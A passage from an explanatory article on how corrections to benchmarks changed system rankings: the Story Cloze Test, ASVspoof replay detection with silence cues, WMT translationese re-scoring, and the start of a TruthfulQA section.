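| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cogcomp | Events, sentiment and topic | 77.6% | 60.8% | −16.8 |
| EndingReg | Style of the endings, without the story | 71.5% | 64.4% | −7.1 |
| word2vec | Words closest in meaning to the story's | 53.9% | 59.4% | +5.5 |
| Last sentiment | Same sentiment as the fourth sentence | 52.2% | 52.5% | +0.3 |
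| Average sentiment | Same sentiment as the whole story | 49.2% | 49.6% | +0.4 |
| Human | Reads the story and both endings | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Among the five systems, only cogcomp and EndingReg changed places. Nine of the ten pairs kept their order, so Kendall's tau is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$.

This makes the ranking look more stable than it was. Of the nine unchanged pairs, six compare one of the two trained systems with a simple baseline, and three compare two baselines. The only pair of trained systems changed order.

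Cogcomp's lead over word2vec, which just matches the vocabulary of the ending to that of the story, also shrank from 23.7 points to 1.4. A 1.4-point lead is about 22 of the 1,571 items and well within sampling noise, so the new test provides little evidence that Cogcomp, the former leader, was better than word2vec.

EndingReg now leads cogcomp by 3.6 points. That is about two standard errors if the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, so the lead is probably real. But EndingReg cannot see the story, so its lead doesn't show that it understands stories better. Its score shows that some unintended cues remain. EndingReg was 21.5 points above chance on the old test and is 14.4 above chance on the new one, so it kept about two thirds of its advantage.

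Sharma and colleagues conclude that cogcomp had learned the biases of version 1.0 instead of understanding the context. Their earlier comparison of the two writing methods complicates this. Cogcomp scored only 64.9% and 64.1% on those endings, while EndingReg still scored about 70%. So around 13 points of cogcomp's 16.8-point drop had already appeared on items whose endings still revealed a lot about the right answer. Perhaps EndingReg had learned new cues from the new endings while cogcomp still relied on the old ones. Sharma and colleagues do not state what data they trained the two systems on, so it is hard to tell whether the cues disappeared or changed.

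They also retested only one of the eight teams' systems. They expected similar trends for the others, but their comparison has no score for msap, which won the competition.

### Were the new stories harder?

The word2vec result is evidence against the idea that cogcomp fell because the new stories were harder. This baseline does not learn from wrong endings, so weaker cues should not have helped it, yet it gained 5.5 points, which is more than sampling noise would easily explain. If most of the final items came from the second method, the original story writers wrote the right endings, which may share more vocabulary with the rest of the story. In that case, the correction made one simple strategy more effective and others less effective.

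Ippolito, Eck and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models*. They trained models only on complete stories, as the test's creators had intended, so the training data contained no wrong endings. The basic model scored 68.8% on the old test and 69.0% on the new one, and an improved model scored 73.0% and 72.1%. If the new stories had been much harder in general, these scores should have dropped too. It seems more likely that cogcomp's score fell because of what it had learned from the old pairs of endings.

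GPT-3's results suggest that the cues mainly helped systems trained on pairs of right and wrong endings. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), the largest GPT-3 model, with no training on the task, scored 51.9% without the story and up to 84.0% with it. So a partial-input baseline can miss a cue if it isn't trained on right and wrong answers, which is probably why the search-engine check in 2016 found nothing.

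### BERT and later models on both versions

Much stronger systems appeared within a year of the correction, and three papers report results for them on both versions. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) adds a module to BERT, called Diff-Net, that compares the two endings. *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT* (Li, Ding and Liu, 2019) introduces TransBERT, a version of BERT trained first on the inference dataset MultiNLI. *EventGround* (2024) tests RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model of the same family.

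| System | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 88.7% | 80.7% | −8.0 |
| BERT + Diff-Net | 90.1% | 82.0% | −8.1 |
| BERT + Diff-Net, endings only | 80.6% | 69.1% | −11.5 |
| TransBERT | 91.8% | 90.3% | −1.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 92.8% | 87.1% | −5.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.7% | 92.3% | −4.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 98.1% | 94.7% | −3.5 |

Without the story, BERT with Diff-Net still scored 69.1% on version 1.5, nearly five points more than EndingReg. A stronger model can evidently use more of the information in the endings, whether that is residual cues or knowledge of what usually happens. But the story also matters more in the new version, where adding it raised the score by almost 13 points, compared with 9.5 in the old one.

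Most of that benefit comes from the fourth sentence of the story. Removing it lowered the score of BERT with Diff-Net by 6.5 points on version 1.0 and 7.1 on version 1.5, while removing any one of the first three sentences changed the score by half a point or less. Putting the sentences in random order lowered it by 0.8 points on version 1.0 and 3.3 on version 1.5. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* concludes that such models treat the sentences as separate clues rather than as events in a sequence. Version 1.5 therefore tests reading somewhat better than version 1.0, but it still does little to test whether a model can follow a plot.

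TransBERT barely fell, even though Li and colleagues trained it for version 1.5 on the old test items, whose cues were stronger. On version 1.0, extra training on MultiNLI raised a smaller BERT from 88.1% to 90.6% with the full story, but only from 77.9% to 78.3% with the endings alone. So although MultiNLI has cues of its own, most of the gain came from connecting the ending with the story, which the test is supposed to measure.

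The six fine-tuned systems in *EventGround* ranked in the same order on both versions of the test, so tau is 1. However, the six are only the three systems in the table and a variant of each with added knowledge about events, and the larger models were well ahead on both versions. Adding TransBERT would change the order, because it was a point behind RoBERTa-base on version 1.0 and three points ahead on version 1.5. But the two had different training data, so the correction may not be the cause.

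Because these models score near the ceiling, the small drops in their scores understate how much the correction affected them. DeBERTa-large's score fell by less than four points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.9% to 5.3%.

It has become difficult to add new models to the corrected ranking, because Sharma and colleagues kept the answers to the new test set hidden and the set was no longer publicly available by September 2023. *EventGround* therefore reports ChatGPT's score on validation items, which was 77.0%, compared with 77.8% on 500 items from the old test. The validation sample was apparently only 100 items, so this is weak evidence that the two versions are equally hard for ChatGPT.

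The original test is still in use. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used XStoryCloze, a multilingual extension, to see how switching off parts of a language model affects its understanding of stories. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two endings without training it on right and wrong pairs, so it had less opportunity to learn the cues that helped the 2017 systems.

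## ASVspoof 2017: silent samples that gave away genuine speech

The cues in the argument and story datasets came from the way people wrote the items. ASVspoof 2017 consists of sound recordings, and its organisers issued a corrected version because some files contained a stretch of digital silence that acted as a cue. They kept the recordings and edited the faulty ones, so the two versions are nearly identical. That should make it easy to measure how much the cue affected scores, but the organisers published new results only for their own baseline.

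ASVspoof is a series of competitions on protecting voice verification, which checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, for example to unlock a smartphone. In a replay attack, someone tries to fool the system by recording the phone owner's voice and playing it to the microphone. In 2017, the teams built detectors to tell genuine speech from replays.

### The equal error rate

A detector gives each recording a score, and a higher score means that the recording is more likely to be genuine. A threshold $\theta$ turns the scores into decisions, which can be wrong in two ways:

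$$P_{\text{miss}}(\theta) = \text{share of genuine recordings with score} \le \theta,$$
$$P_{\text{fa}}(\theta) = \text{share of replays with score} > \theta.$$

A higher threshold stops more replays but also rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of replays accepted equals the share of genuine speakers rejected.

Suppose five genuine recordings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and ten replays score 0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

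| Threshold | Genuine recordings rejected | Replays accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

The EER of this invented detector is 20%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%. A program that always gives the more common answer can have high accuracy, but it won't have a low EER. The 2017 test set has 1,298 genuine recordings and 12,008 replays, so a program that called everything a replay would be 90% accurate. However, finding the threshold for the EER requires the right answers, which nobody has when a detector is in use.

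*The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* (Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2017) reports that an ordinary voice verification system had an EER of 1.76% against impostors who made no effort to sound like the owner, and 31.46% against replays of the owner's voice.

### The 2017 competition

The genuine speech came from RedDots, a collection of short phrases such as "OK Google" that volunteers recorded on Android phones. Contributors played these recordings and re-recorded them with other equipment, in places ranging from a noisy balcony to a room without echoes. In a few cases, the sound travelled from the player to the recorder through a wire instead of the air. The training set has about 1,500 genuine recordings and about 1,500 replayed ones. Most combinations of room, player and recorder in the test set do not occur in the training set.

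Forty-nine teams submitted scores, one of them late. The winner, listed anonymously as S01, combined three detectors and reached an EER of 6.73%. The late entry scored 7.00%, the official runner-up 12.34%, and the last system 45.55%. The organisers' baseline had an EER of 24.77%, and 20 of the 48 teams that submitted on time beat it. Twenty-five systems scored between 20% and 30%, with an average gap of less than half a percentage point between adjacent systems.

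### Why zeros mark a recording as genuine

A digital recording is a list of numbers, here 16,000 for each second of sound. Some of the RedDots originals contained stretches in which every number was exactly zero. Even a quiet room doesn't normally produce this, because a microphone and its circuits add a little noise. When someone plays such a file through a loudspeaker and records it again, the second microphone picks up noise from the room and adds its own, so the zeros become small non-zero numbers. A program that labels any recording with a long run of exact zeros as genuine would therefore be right every time it used this rule.

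This rule would probably be useless in practice. Genuine and replayed speech would both reach the verification system through the same microphone, so any zeros the device inserted would appear in both.

The baseline shows how a few silent moments can decide the result for a whole recording. It cuts a recording into $T$ short frames and compares two statistical models, one of genuine speech and one of replays. Its score for the frames $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

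$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log P(x_t \mid \text{genuine}) - \log P(x_t \mid \text{replay})\big].$$

The replay model's training data contained no frames of zeros, so the model gives such a frame an extremely low probability, and the difference in the brackets is huge. If 195 frames of speech each contribute −0.5, which points slightly towards a replay, and five frames of zeros each contribute +100, the average is about +2 and the system classifies the recording as genuine.

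Models of this type were easy to fool on the original data. Chettri and Sturm fooled them by adding 60 milliseconds of zeros to the recordings, in an experiment that Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020) later described in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*.

### Version 2.0 and the official ranking

Chettri, Ricardo Violato in Brazil and Pavel Korshunov in Switzerland, with their colleagues, told the organisers about the problem after the competition. The organisers released Version 2.0 in February 2018. In *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, Delgado, Todisco and colleagues (2018) describe it as a correction of anomalies, mostly involving zeros, that affected few recordings but could still influence results. The release also included the right answers for the test set and details of the rooms and devices.

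Delgado and colleagues ran two forms of the baseline on both versions of the dataset. The EER fell from 24.77% to 23.44% for the form trained on all the available data, and from 30.69% to 29.80% for the form trained on less data. Removing a helpful cue should raise the error rate, so the zeros evidently did not help the baseline overall. The changes are small, however, with the larger one corresponding to about 17 of the 1,298 genuine recordings.

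They did not re-score or re-run any of the 49 submissions, so the effect of the correction on the official ranking is unknown. A change of about one point could easily have reordered the middle of the table, where scores were close. If every other system had kept its old error rate, the baseline's improvement would have moved it past one team.

Delgado and colleagues warn that the zeros could have a larger effect on systems that learn to focus on particular moments in a recording. After the competition, Tom, Jain and Dey built such a system, which reached an EER of 0% on Version 1.0. Chettri and colleagues cite this result as an example of suspiciously good performance. The zeros can't fully explain it, since most genuine recordings had none, but the dataset also contained other cues.

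The organisers had the teams' submitted scores, so they could have found part of the answer by leaving out the affected recordings and recalculating each team's EER.

Rebuilt systems are a poor substitute for the originals. In *Analysing Replay Spoofing Countermeasure Performance Under Varied Conditions*, Chettri, Sturm and Benetos (2018) adapted a neural network from the winning entry and got an EER of 28.2% on Version 2.0. In 2020 the same three researchers adapted it again, with longer excerpts and finer pitch detail, and got 10.7%. The difference between these two results is many times larger than the effect of the correction on the baseline.

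### What Version 2.0 still gave away

Chettri and colleagues inspected every training and development recording in Version 2.0, as well as the genuine test recordings. They found several cues that remained, including more zero-valued samples.

| Cue | Genuine training recordings | Replayed training recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No speech in the first 300 milliseconds | 60% | 31% |
| A click at the start | 36% | 2% |
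| More than 10 milliseconds of zeros at the start | 19% | 0% |
| A telephone keypad tone near the start | 0% | 46% |

The tones come from the way contributors made the replays. They joined many recordings into one long file with a tone between each pair, played the whole file, and then cut the result at the tones, sometimes leaving part of a tone behind. The zeros are harder to explain. The organisers had set out to remove them, but 131 of the genuine test recordings still began with them.

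To find out which cues mattered, Chettri and colleagues trained five detectors on Version 2.0 and then altered the test recordings, keeping each detector and its threshold fixed. They first cut the opening 100 milliseconds from genuine recordings that began with a click and that the detectors had classified correctly. The network adapted from the winning system rejected 118 of 513 of these shortened recordings (23%), and the other four detectors rejected between 7% and 12%.

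Chettri and colleagues also copied a click from one training recording and pasted it into replays that the detectors had caught. The adapted network then accepted 46% of them, and a detector similar to the organisers' baseline accepted 55%. Adding 100 milliseconds of zeros also made a smaller neural network accept replays that it had rejected. They present these results as a security weakness, but they edited the finished files, so it isn't clear that these edits would work through a loudspeaker, particularly the zeros, which playback would turn into noise.

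Removing the keypad tones changed no detector's decision on more than about 2% of the affected replays. The tones occurred in nearly half of the replayed training recordings and in none of the genuine ones, so by frequency alone they should have been the better cue. Chettri and colleagues suggest that the detectors didn't need the tones because replays have so many other signs of the recording process. It is therefore risky to infer how much a cue has raised scores from how often it occurs.

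### Discarding everything but the speech

Trimming the audio before and after the speech removes all these cues at once. When Chettri and colleagues trimmed only the test recordings, the share of genuine recordings that the adapted network rejected rose from 10.7% to 50.7%. Some of that increase may have occurred because the network was trained on untrimmed recordings, which begin differently, so they then retrained and tested the detectors on trimmed recordings.

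| Detector | EER, untrimmed | EER, trimmed and retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network adapted from the winner | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Smaller network | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Statistical model, as in the baseline | 13.7% | 18.3% |
| Summary of the recording, cosine distance | 14.8% | 18.9% |
| Summary of the recording, support vector machine | 15.6% | 19.3% |
| Network that judges one frame at a time | 29.0% | 15.9% |

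The first five detectors kept their order, so Kendall's tau for them is 1. The sixth, which Chettri and colleagues designed to be less sensitive to the cues, rose from last place to third, passing three others and lowering tau for all six to 0.6. The adapted network's lead over the smaller one shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2 points, which is about two genuine recordings.

The sixth detector's improvement suggests that a cue in the training data can hurt performance as well as help it. On the development set, the detector's error rate was about the same with trimming (12.9%) as without it (11.6%). On the test set, which included many new rooms and devices, trimming nearly halved the error rate. The detector may have learned a pattern in the non-speech that held only for the places where contributors recorded the training and development data.

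The retrained detectors were also more resistant to manipulation. Adding a click to every test recording raised the adapted network's EER from 14.6% to 18.0%, compared with a rise from 10.7% to 36.2% for the untrimmed version.

However, trimming also removes legitimate evidence of replay. The moments before someone speaks contain room noise and traces of the equipment, and a replay has passed through more equipment than a live voice. The rise from 10.7% to 14.6% therefore does not precisely measure how much the unintended cues had helped. More than 60 papers had used the dataset by 2020, and the published figures alone do not show how much their results depended on each kind of evidence.

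### The length of silence in later editions

The 2019 competition covered computer-generated voices as well as replays. The organisers simulated the replays, which gave them more control over the acoustics, as Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *ASVspoof 2019*. The organisers also made the equal error rate (EER) secondary to a measure that also counts the verification system's errors.

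Silence also revealed which recordings were genuine in the data on computer-generated voices. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end. This time the speech generators caused the difference. Their developers usually trim the silence from the training data, so the generated speech starts and stops abruptly.

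Müller and colleagues then built a partial-input baseline, a small neural network whose only input was the length of the opening silence in seconds. It had an EER of 15.1% on the 2019 test set. They also trained three much larger networks, which had EERs between 5.9% and 8.3% on the full recordings. When the silence was trimmed from both training and test recordings, these EERs rose to between 26% and 28%, worse than the small network's 15.1%.

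Retraining on trimmed recordings recovered part of the loss. One of the three networks had an EER of about 35% when trained on full recordings and tested on trimmed ones, compared with 27% when both sets were trimmed. Most of the loss remained, so unfamiliar input can't be the main explanation. Müller and colleagues accept that a detector may fairly use the content of a silence, such as missing background noise. They object to the use of its length, which they think should be distributed evenly between genuine and fake recordings.

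The organisers of the 2021 competition tested this on the teams' own systems by removing the non-speech from a hidden part of the test set (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *ASVspoof 2021*). The teams scored this part along with the rest without knowing about it. For generated voices sent over telephone lines, the leading systems had equal error rates below 10% on the ordinary test and above 20% on the hidden part.

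| Baseline | Full recordings | Without pauses between words | Without silence at the ends | Without any non-speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B01 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 34.5% | 34.4% |
| B02 | 19.3% | 19.2% | 33.7% | 33.6% |
| B03 | 9.3% | 8.8% | 34.0% | 35.1% |
| B04 | 9.5% | 7.8% | 35.0% | 38.0% |

Removing the pauses between words did not worsen results, but removing the silence at the two ends worsened them by 14 to 26 points. The ranking also nearly reversed. B03 and B04 led by more than six points on full recordings but came last when all non-speech was removed. Tau between the first and last columns is −0.67, and it is the same on the competition's main measure. Most of the gaps in the last column are small, so the evidence that B03 and B04 lost their lead is stronger than the evidence for the exact new order.

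The organisers left the hidden part out of the official ranking, so a system could still rank higher by measuring silence. In the replay competition, however, they shortened long silences at both ends of the recordings, and removing all the non-speech raised the baselines' error rates by less than seven points.

In the 2021 competition on compressed deepfakes, the same cue may have made detectors look worse. The winner's EER was 15.6%, but it was 0.6% when all the genuine recordings came from the collection that supplied the training data. Genuine recordings from two other collections caused most of the errors. Those recordings had a different share of silence, and Liu and colleagues think the systems may have learned to recognise genuine speech partly by the silence typical of the first collection. The collections also differed in their speakers and recording conditions, so silence is only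 one possible cause.

The next edition, ASVspoof 5, used new source material. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the speech came from far more speakers and more varied surroundings than before, and that contributors tested their fakes against stand-in detectors. New recordings can introduce unintended cues, as the new endings did in the Story Cloze Test. Müller and colleagues' one-number network would be an easy way to check for the silence cue.

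## Machine translation at WMT 2016–2018: removing test text that was itself translated

The ASVspoof organisers had every team's scores but did not recalculate the ranking without the faulty recordings. Researchers have done this kind of recalculation for machine translation. WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition in which teams translate the same news articles. Until 2018, about half of the text was already a translation, which made it easier to translate. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, removed that half and recalculated 34 rankings from 2016 to 2018, covering 17 translation directions, such as Chinese to English.

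The re-scoring used no new translations or ratings. It was possible because WMT publishes its human judgements and labels each article in the test files with its original language.

### How WMT ranks the systems

WMT tried out a method called direct assessment in 2016 and has based its official ranking on it since 2017. A rater sees a system's output next to a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the output expresses the reference's meaning. The rater does not see the source text, so they don't need to know the source language.

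Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers standardise the marks. If a rater's marks have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a mark of $x$ becomes

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

A system's final score is the average of these values over its sentences. Standardisation can change the order of the systems. For Chinese to English in 2017, uedin-nmt had the highest average mark, 73.8, but SogouKnowing-nmt, with 73.2, came first after standardisation.

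The organisers then use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a significance test, to group the systems into clusters, and they treat systems in the same cluster as tied. A new cluster begins only where the systems above significantly outperform those below, so a long run of systems separated by small gaps can form one cluster, even if the first and last are far apart. For English to Latvian in 2017, 16 of the 17 systems formed a single cluster, although their average scores ranged from 54.4 down to 33.3.

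### Why translated source text is easier

To build a test set for English and another language, the organisers had about 1,500 English sentences translated into the other language and about 1,500 sentences in that language translated into English. They used all 3,000 pairs to test translation in both directions, which halved the cost. The 2017 Chinese-to-English test was smaller, with 1,000 sentences originally written in Chinese and 1,001 translated from English.

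Translators tend to simplify, spell out what the original left implicit, prefer conventional wording and carry over some features of the source language. Linguists call the result translationese. A Chinese text translated from English may keep some English habits, which make it easier to translate back into English than ordinary Chinese. Translationese therefore raises scores above what systems would get in ordinary use, where the source text has seldom been translated from the target language. It doesn't point to a right answer the way the word "not" does in the argument task.

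The issue became prominent when *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) claimed that Microsoft's system had reached human parity on the 2017 Chinese test. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) split the test by original language. The human translation was better than the machine translation where the source was originally written in Chinese, but the two did not differ significantly where the source was itself a translation.

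### How far the scores fell

Zhang and Toral compared the best system's average score on the whole test set with the best score on original text alone. The score on original text was lower in all 34 cases, but the size of the drop varied widely.

| Direction and year | Best system, whole test | Change on original text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Turkish, 2017 | 53.4 | −13.4 |
| English to Latvian, 2017 | 54.4 | −11.2 |
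| English to Finnish, 2018 | 64.7 | −7.7 |
| English to Russian, 2018 | 72.0 | −7.4 |
| German to English, 2018 | 79.9 | −3.8 |
| English to German, 2018 | 85.5 | −1.9 |
| Chinese to English, 2018 | 78.8 | −1.3 |
| Russian to English, 2018 | 81.0 | −0.1 |

Where removing the translated text put a different system first, the listed change is the difference between two systems' scores. For English to Turkish in 2018, the listed drop is 4.1 points, but the official leader's own score fell by 5.2.

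Drops tended to be larger where translation quality was lower. Across the 2018 translation directions, Zhang and Toral report a correlation above 0.75 in absolute value between the best system's score and its drop, and no significant link between the drop and how closely the two languages are related. Part of the first correlation is an artifact, because the score they used was the one on original text, which is also used to calculate the drop. A system that happens to do badly on the original half will therefore have both a low score and a large drop.

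Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, examined the same question at about the same time for every system from 2017 and 2018, not only the best. They subtracted each system's score on original text from its score on translated text. In every translation direction, more than nine in ten systems did better on the translated text. The table gives the mean gap in points for each language paired with English, with the average of the two directions in the last column.

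| Language | Into English | Out of English | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 1.7 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| Latvian | 3.2 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Chinese | 3.6 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Finnish | 4.5 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Czech | 5.2 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| Turkish | 5.3 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Estonian | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| German | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the two halves contain different articles, so one half might be harder for reasons unrelated to translationese, but they think random selection of news articles makes the comparison good enough. Comparing the two translation directions gives a rough check. If articles from English newspapers were harder, the gap would be wider when systems translate out of English, where those articles are the original half, and narrower when systems translate into English, where they are the translated half. Six of the eight languages fit this pattern.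 Averaging the gaps for the two directions cancels the extra difficulty if it is about the same in both, and these averages vary much less than the separate gaps.

On this reading, translationese may have helped Russian to English systems about as much as others, and their scores may have dropped by only 0.1 points because the translated half of their test set had harder articles. The references are also translations in one half and original writing in the other, which could affect the raters' marks.

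### How far the order changed

Zhang and Toral measured the agreement between the official ranking and the ranking on original text in two ways. "Without ties", every change of place counts, even inside a cluster. "With ties", all systems in a cluster share a rank. The usual formula for tau with ties, which reproduces their figures, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_1)(P - T_2)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of systems, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings, and $C$ and $D$ now count only pairs tied in neither.

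For German to English in 2017, tau is 0.345 without ties and 0.939 with them. For English to Finnish in 2018, the values are 0.303 and 0.968. These figures suggest that systems moved a lot within clusters but hardly at all between them.

The low values are wrong, however, except the one for Finnish to English in 2018. With 11 systems there are 55 pairs, and a tau of 0.345 would require 18 of them to change order. In Zhang and Toral's appendix, only two pairs of neighbours swap places in the German to English ranking, which gives a tau of $(53-2)/55 = 0.93$. For six of the 34 rankings, the printed tau differs from the one calculated from the system orders in their tables. The table below shows these six, along with Finnish to English in 2018.

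| Ranking | Without ties, as printed | Without ties, from the listed order | With ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Finnish, 2018 | 0.303 | 0.85 | 0.968 |
| German to English, 2017 | 0.345 | 0.93 | 0.939 |
| English to Czech, 2017 | 0.451 | 0.93 | 0.904 |
| English to German, 2018 | 0.533 | 0.97 | 0.856 |
| Chinese to English, 2017 | 0.633 | 0.87 | 0.923 |
| Russian to English, 2016 | 0.733 | 0.82 | 0.557 |
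| Finnish to English, 2018 | 0.556 | 0.56 | 1.000 |

After this recount, Finnish to English in 2018 is the only ranking of the 34 with a tau below 0.8. On original text, the third and fourth systems swapped places with the sixth and seventh. The top seven systems were tied both in the official ranking and on original text, so tau is 1 when ties are taken into account.

Zhang and Toral's conclusion that systems mostly moved within their clusters still holds. Across all 34 rankings, about 90 of nearly 1,900 pairs of systems (about 5%) changed order, and about 80 of those pairs had officially been tied. No system ended up in a higher cluster than a system that had officially been in a cluster above it.

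The coefficient with ties, by contrast, falls below 1 because the borders of the clusters move. In German to English in 2017, five systems shared second place and LIUM-NMT was alone in a cluster below them. On original text, LIUM-NMT was no longer significantly worse and joined the five. The number of tied pairs rose from 13 to 18, so $\tau_b = 37/\sqrt{42 \times 37} = 0.939$, even though no two systems from different clusters swapped order. The same is true of the lowest value with ties, 0.557 for Russian to English in 2016. Four systems had shared first place and five had shared fifth, but on original text all nine formed one cluster.

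That Russian ranking also contains the largest move that Zhang and Toral highlight. PROMT's rule-based system rose from fifth place to first, tied with eight others. Its average mark was higher on original text (73.0) than on the whole test (72.1), while most systems' marks fell. This may be more than luck, because the same kind of PROMT system entered three other competitions in the data and moved up one place in each. A rule-based system translates with rules instead of learning from large collections of existing translations, so it may benefit less when the source text resembles those translations. Four entries from one company are only weak evidence that translationese favours some kinds of system over others.

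### Chinese to English in 2017

Sixteen systems competed in this direction. The table shows the standardised scores of the official top six, with each system's place among all sixteen in brackets.

| System | Whole test | Original Chinese | Translated from English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SogouKnowing-nmt | 0.209 (1) | 0.161 (2) | 0.257 (2) |
| uedin-nmt | 0.208 (2) | 0.101 (3) | 0.316 (1) |
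| xmunmt | 0.184 (3) | 0.167 (1) | 0.202 (4) |
| online-B | 0.113 (4) | 0.081 (4) | 0.145 (5) |
| online-A | 0.109 (5) | 0.012 (6) | 0.208 (3) |
| NRC | 0.079 (6) | 0.064 (5) | 0.093 (7) |

The third-listed system, xmunmt, became first on text originally written in Chinese. But WMT had officially tied the top three systems, so it had never ranked SogouKnowing-nmt statistically above xmunmt. The new lead is only 0.006, while the difference between two systems on one half of the test set has a standard error of around 0.04. This estimate is based on about 2,400 assessments per system, or roughly 1,200 for each half, and standardised marks with a standard deviation of about 1. In unstandardised marks, SogouKnowing-nmt was still slightly ahead, by 71.9 to 71.7.

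The effect of translated text varied by system. It raised uedin-nmt's average score by 6.6 points compared with original Chinese, but xmunmt's by only 1.2. If the difference is real, it matters to anyone choosing between the two systems to translate ordinary Chinese news. However, these are the most extreme cases among sixteen systems, and selecting extremes exaggerates differences due to chance.

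Lower in the ranking, online-F rose from fifteenth to twelfth, but again it passed only systems it had been tied with. The number of clusters fell from six to four. The leading cluster grew from three systems to five when online-B and NRC joined it, so the corrected ranking narrows down the best system less than the official one did.

### Statistical power and the claim of human parity

A smaller test can merge clusters even if the removed text was no easier than the rest. In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, the published version of their study, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) point out that Zhang and Toral did not consider statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. They calculated it for the test that WMT uses. When two systems are so close that a translation by the better one gets the lower mark 47% of the time, the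 test detects the difference 81% of the time with 1,485 rated translations per system, 53% with 770, and 8% with 55.

Low statistical power matters most when a claim depends on finding no significant difference, as a claim of human parity does. Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 judgements per system, but Graham and colleagues found that raters had scored the same translations many times. For the half of the test set originally written in Chinese, there were 828 valid judgements of only 92 distinct translations. On that half, the human translation averaged 67.1 and the best machine output 64.8, with no significant difference. On the half that had been translated into Chinese, three machine systems scored significantly higher than the human translation.

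Graham and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only original Chinese, and showed raters each sentence within its document. With about 900 distinct translations for each, the human version scored 80.3 and Microsoft's best system 76.5, a significant difference. They also asked raters to score whole documents, about 110 for each. The human version again scored higher, by 78.9 to 76.0, but not significantly. A researcher with only the document ratings could have announced human parity under Hassan and colleagues' definition, but the more numerous sentence ratings showed that Microsoft's system had not reached it on this test.

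### Comparing the two halves directly

Graham and colleagues also compared rankings, using the original half and the translated half. This comparison is stricter than Zhang and Toral's, which set the original half against the whole test. Because the whole test includes the original half, those two rankings agree partly by construction. For human marks in 2017 and 2018, the median tau over 28 rankings was 0.81. The lowest was 0.40, for Turkish to English in 2018. Only five systems were ranked there, so three reversed pairs were enough to lower tau to 0.40. All five had officially been tied, according to Zhang and Toral's tables.

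Agreement was weaker for BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a system's output shares with the reference. The median tau for the same 28 competitions was 0.74, and Graham and colleagues list values as low as 0.20 for Turkish to English in 2018 and 0.18 for English to Russian in 2016. Human and BLEU scores also differed on which half was easier. For English to German, 97% of systems got higher human scores on the translated half, while 98% got higher BLEU scores on the original half, though the BLEU figure covers a slightly longer period. BLEU scores on different sentences are hard to compare, so this difference is less worrying than the changes in ranking.

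In back-translation, developers machine-translate target-language text into the source language and train on the resulting pairs, so their system learns from source text that is itself a translation. Edunov and others (2019), cited by Graham and colleagues, found that this method raised BLEU disproportionately on translated source text. Human raters also saw a solid improvement on original text, so the method did help, but BLEU on a half-translated test gave a distorted measure of how much.

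Neither Zhang and Toral nor Graham and colleagues ran a control that removed random halves of the test set, although the stored judgements would allow one. They therefore could not separate the effect of translationese on system rankings from the noise of a smaller test set. The rise in absolute scores is much less likely to be noise, because nearly every system scored higher on the translated half in every translation direction.

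### The test sets from 2019

WMT stopped using translated source text in nearly all its news tests in 2019. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) cites the preprint by Graham and colleagues on the distortion such text may cause. Graham, Haddow and Koehn, who also co-authored the WMT report, later wrote that their analysis had motivated the change.

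Discarding half of each test would have reduced its statistical power, so for language pairs that had appeared before, the organisers collected about 2,000 original sentences in each language, compared with 1,500 in the old design. They used each set in one direction only. Language pairs new to WMT, such as English and Gujarati, got about 1,000 sentences per direction. This design required more translation work because the two directions no longer shared any sentences.

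There were two exceptions. The French and German test set mixed articles originally written in each language. For German to Czech, the organisers paired the German and Czech translations of their English articles, so the systems translated German text that was itself a translation from English.

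## TruthfulQA: answers that can be picked without the question

Unlike the translated source text that made the WMT tests easier, the wording of the answer options in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, helps to identify the true answer. Its creators corrected the multiple-choice version in January 2025, and another group corrected that version again in September 2026. Both groups compared models' scores before and after their corrections.

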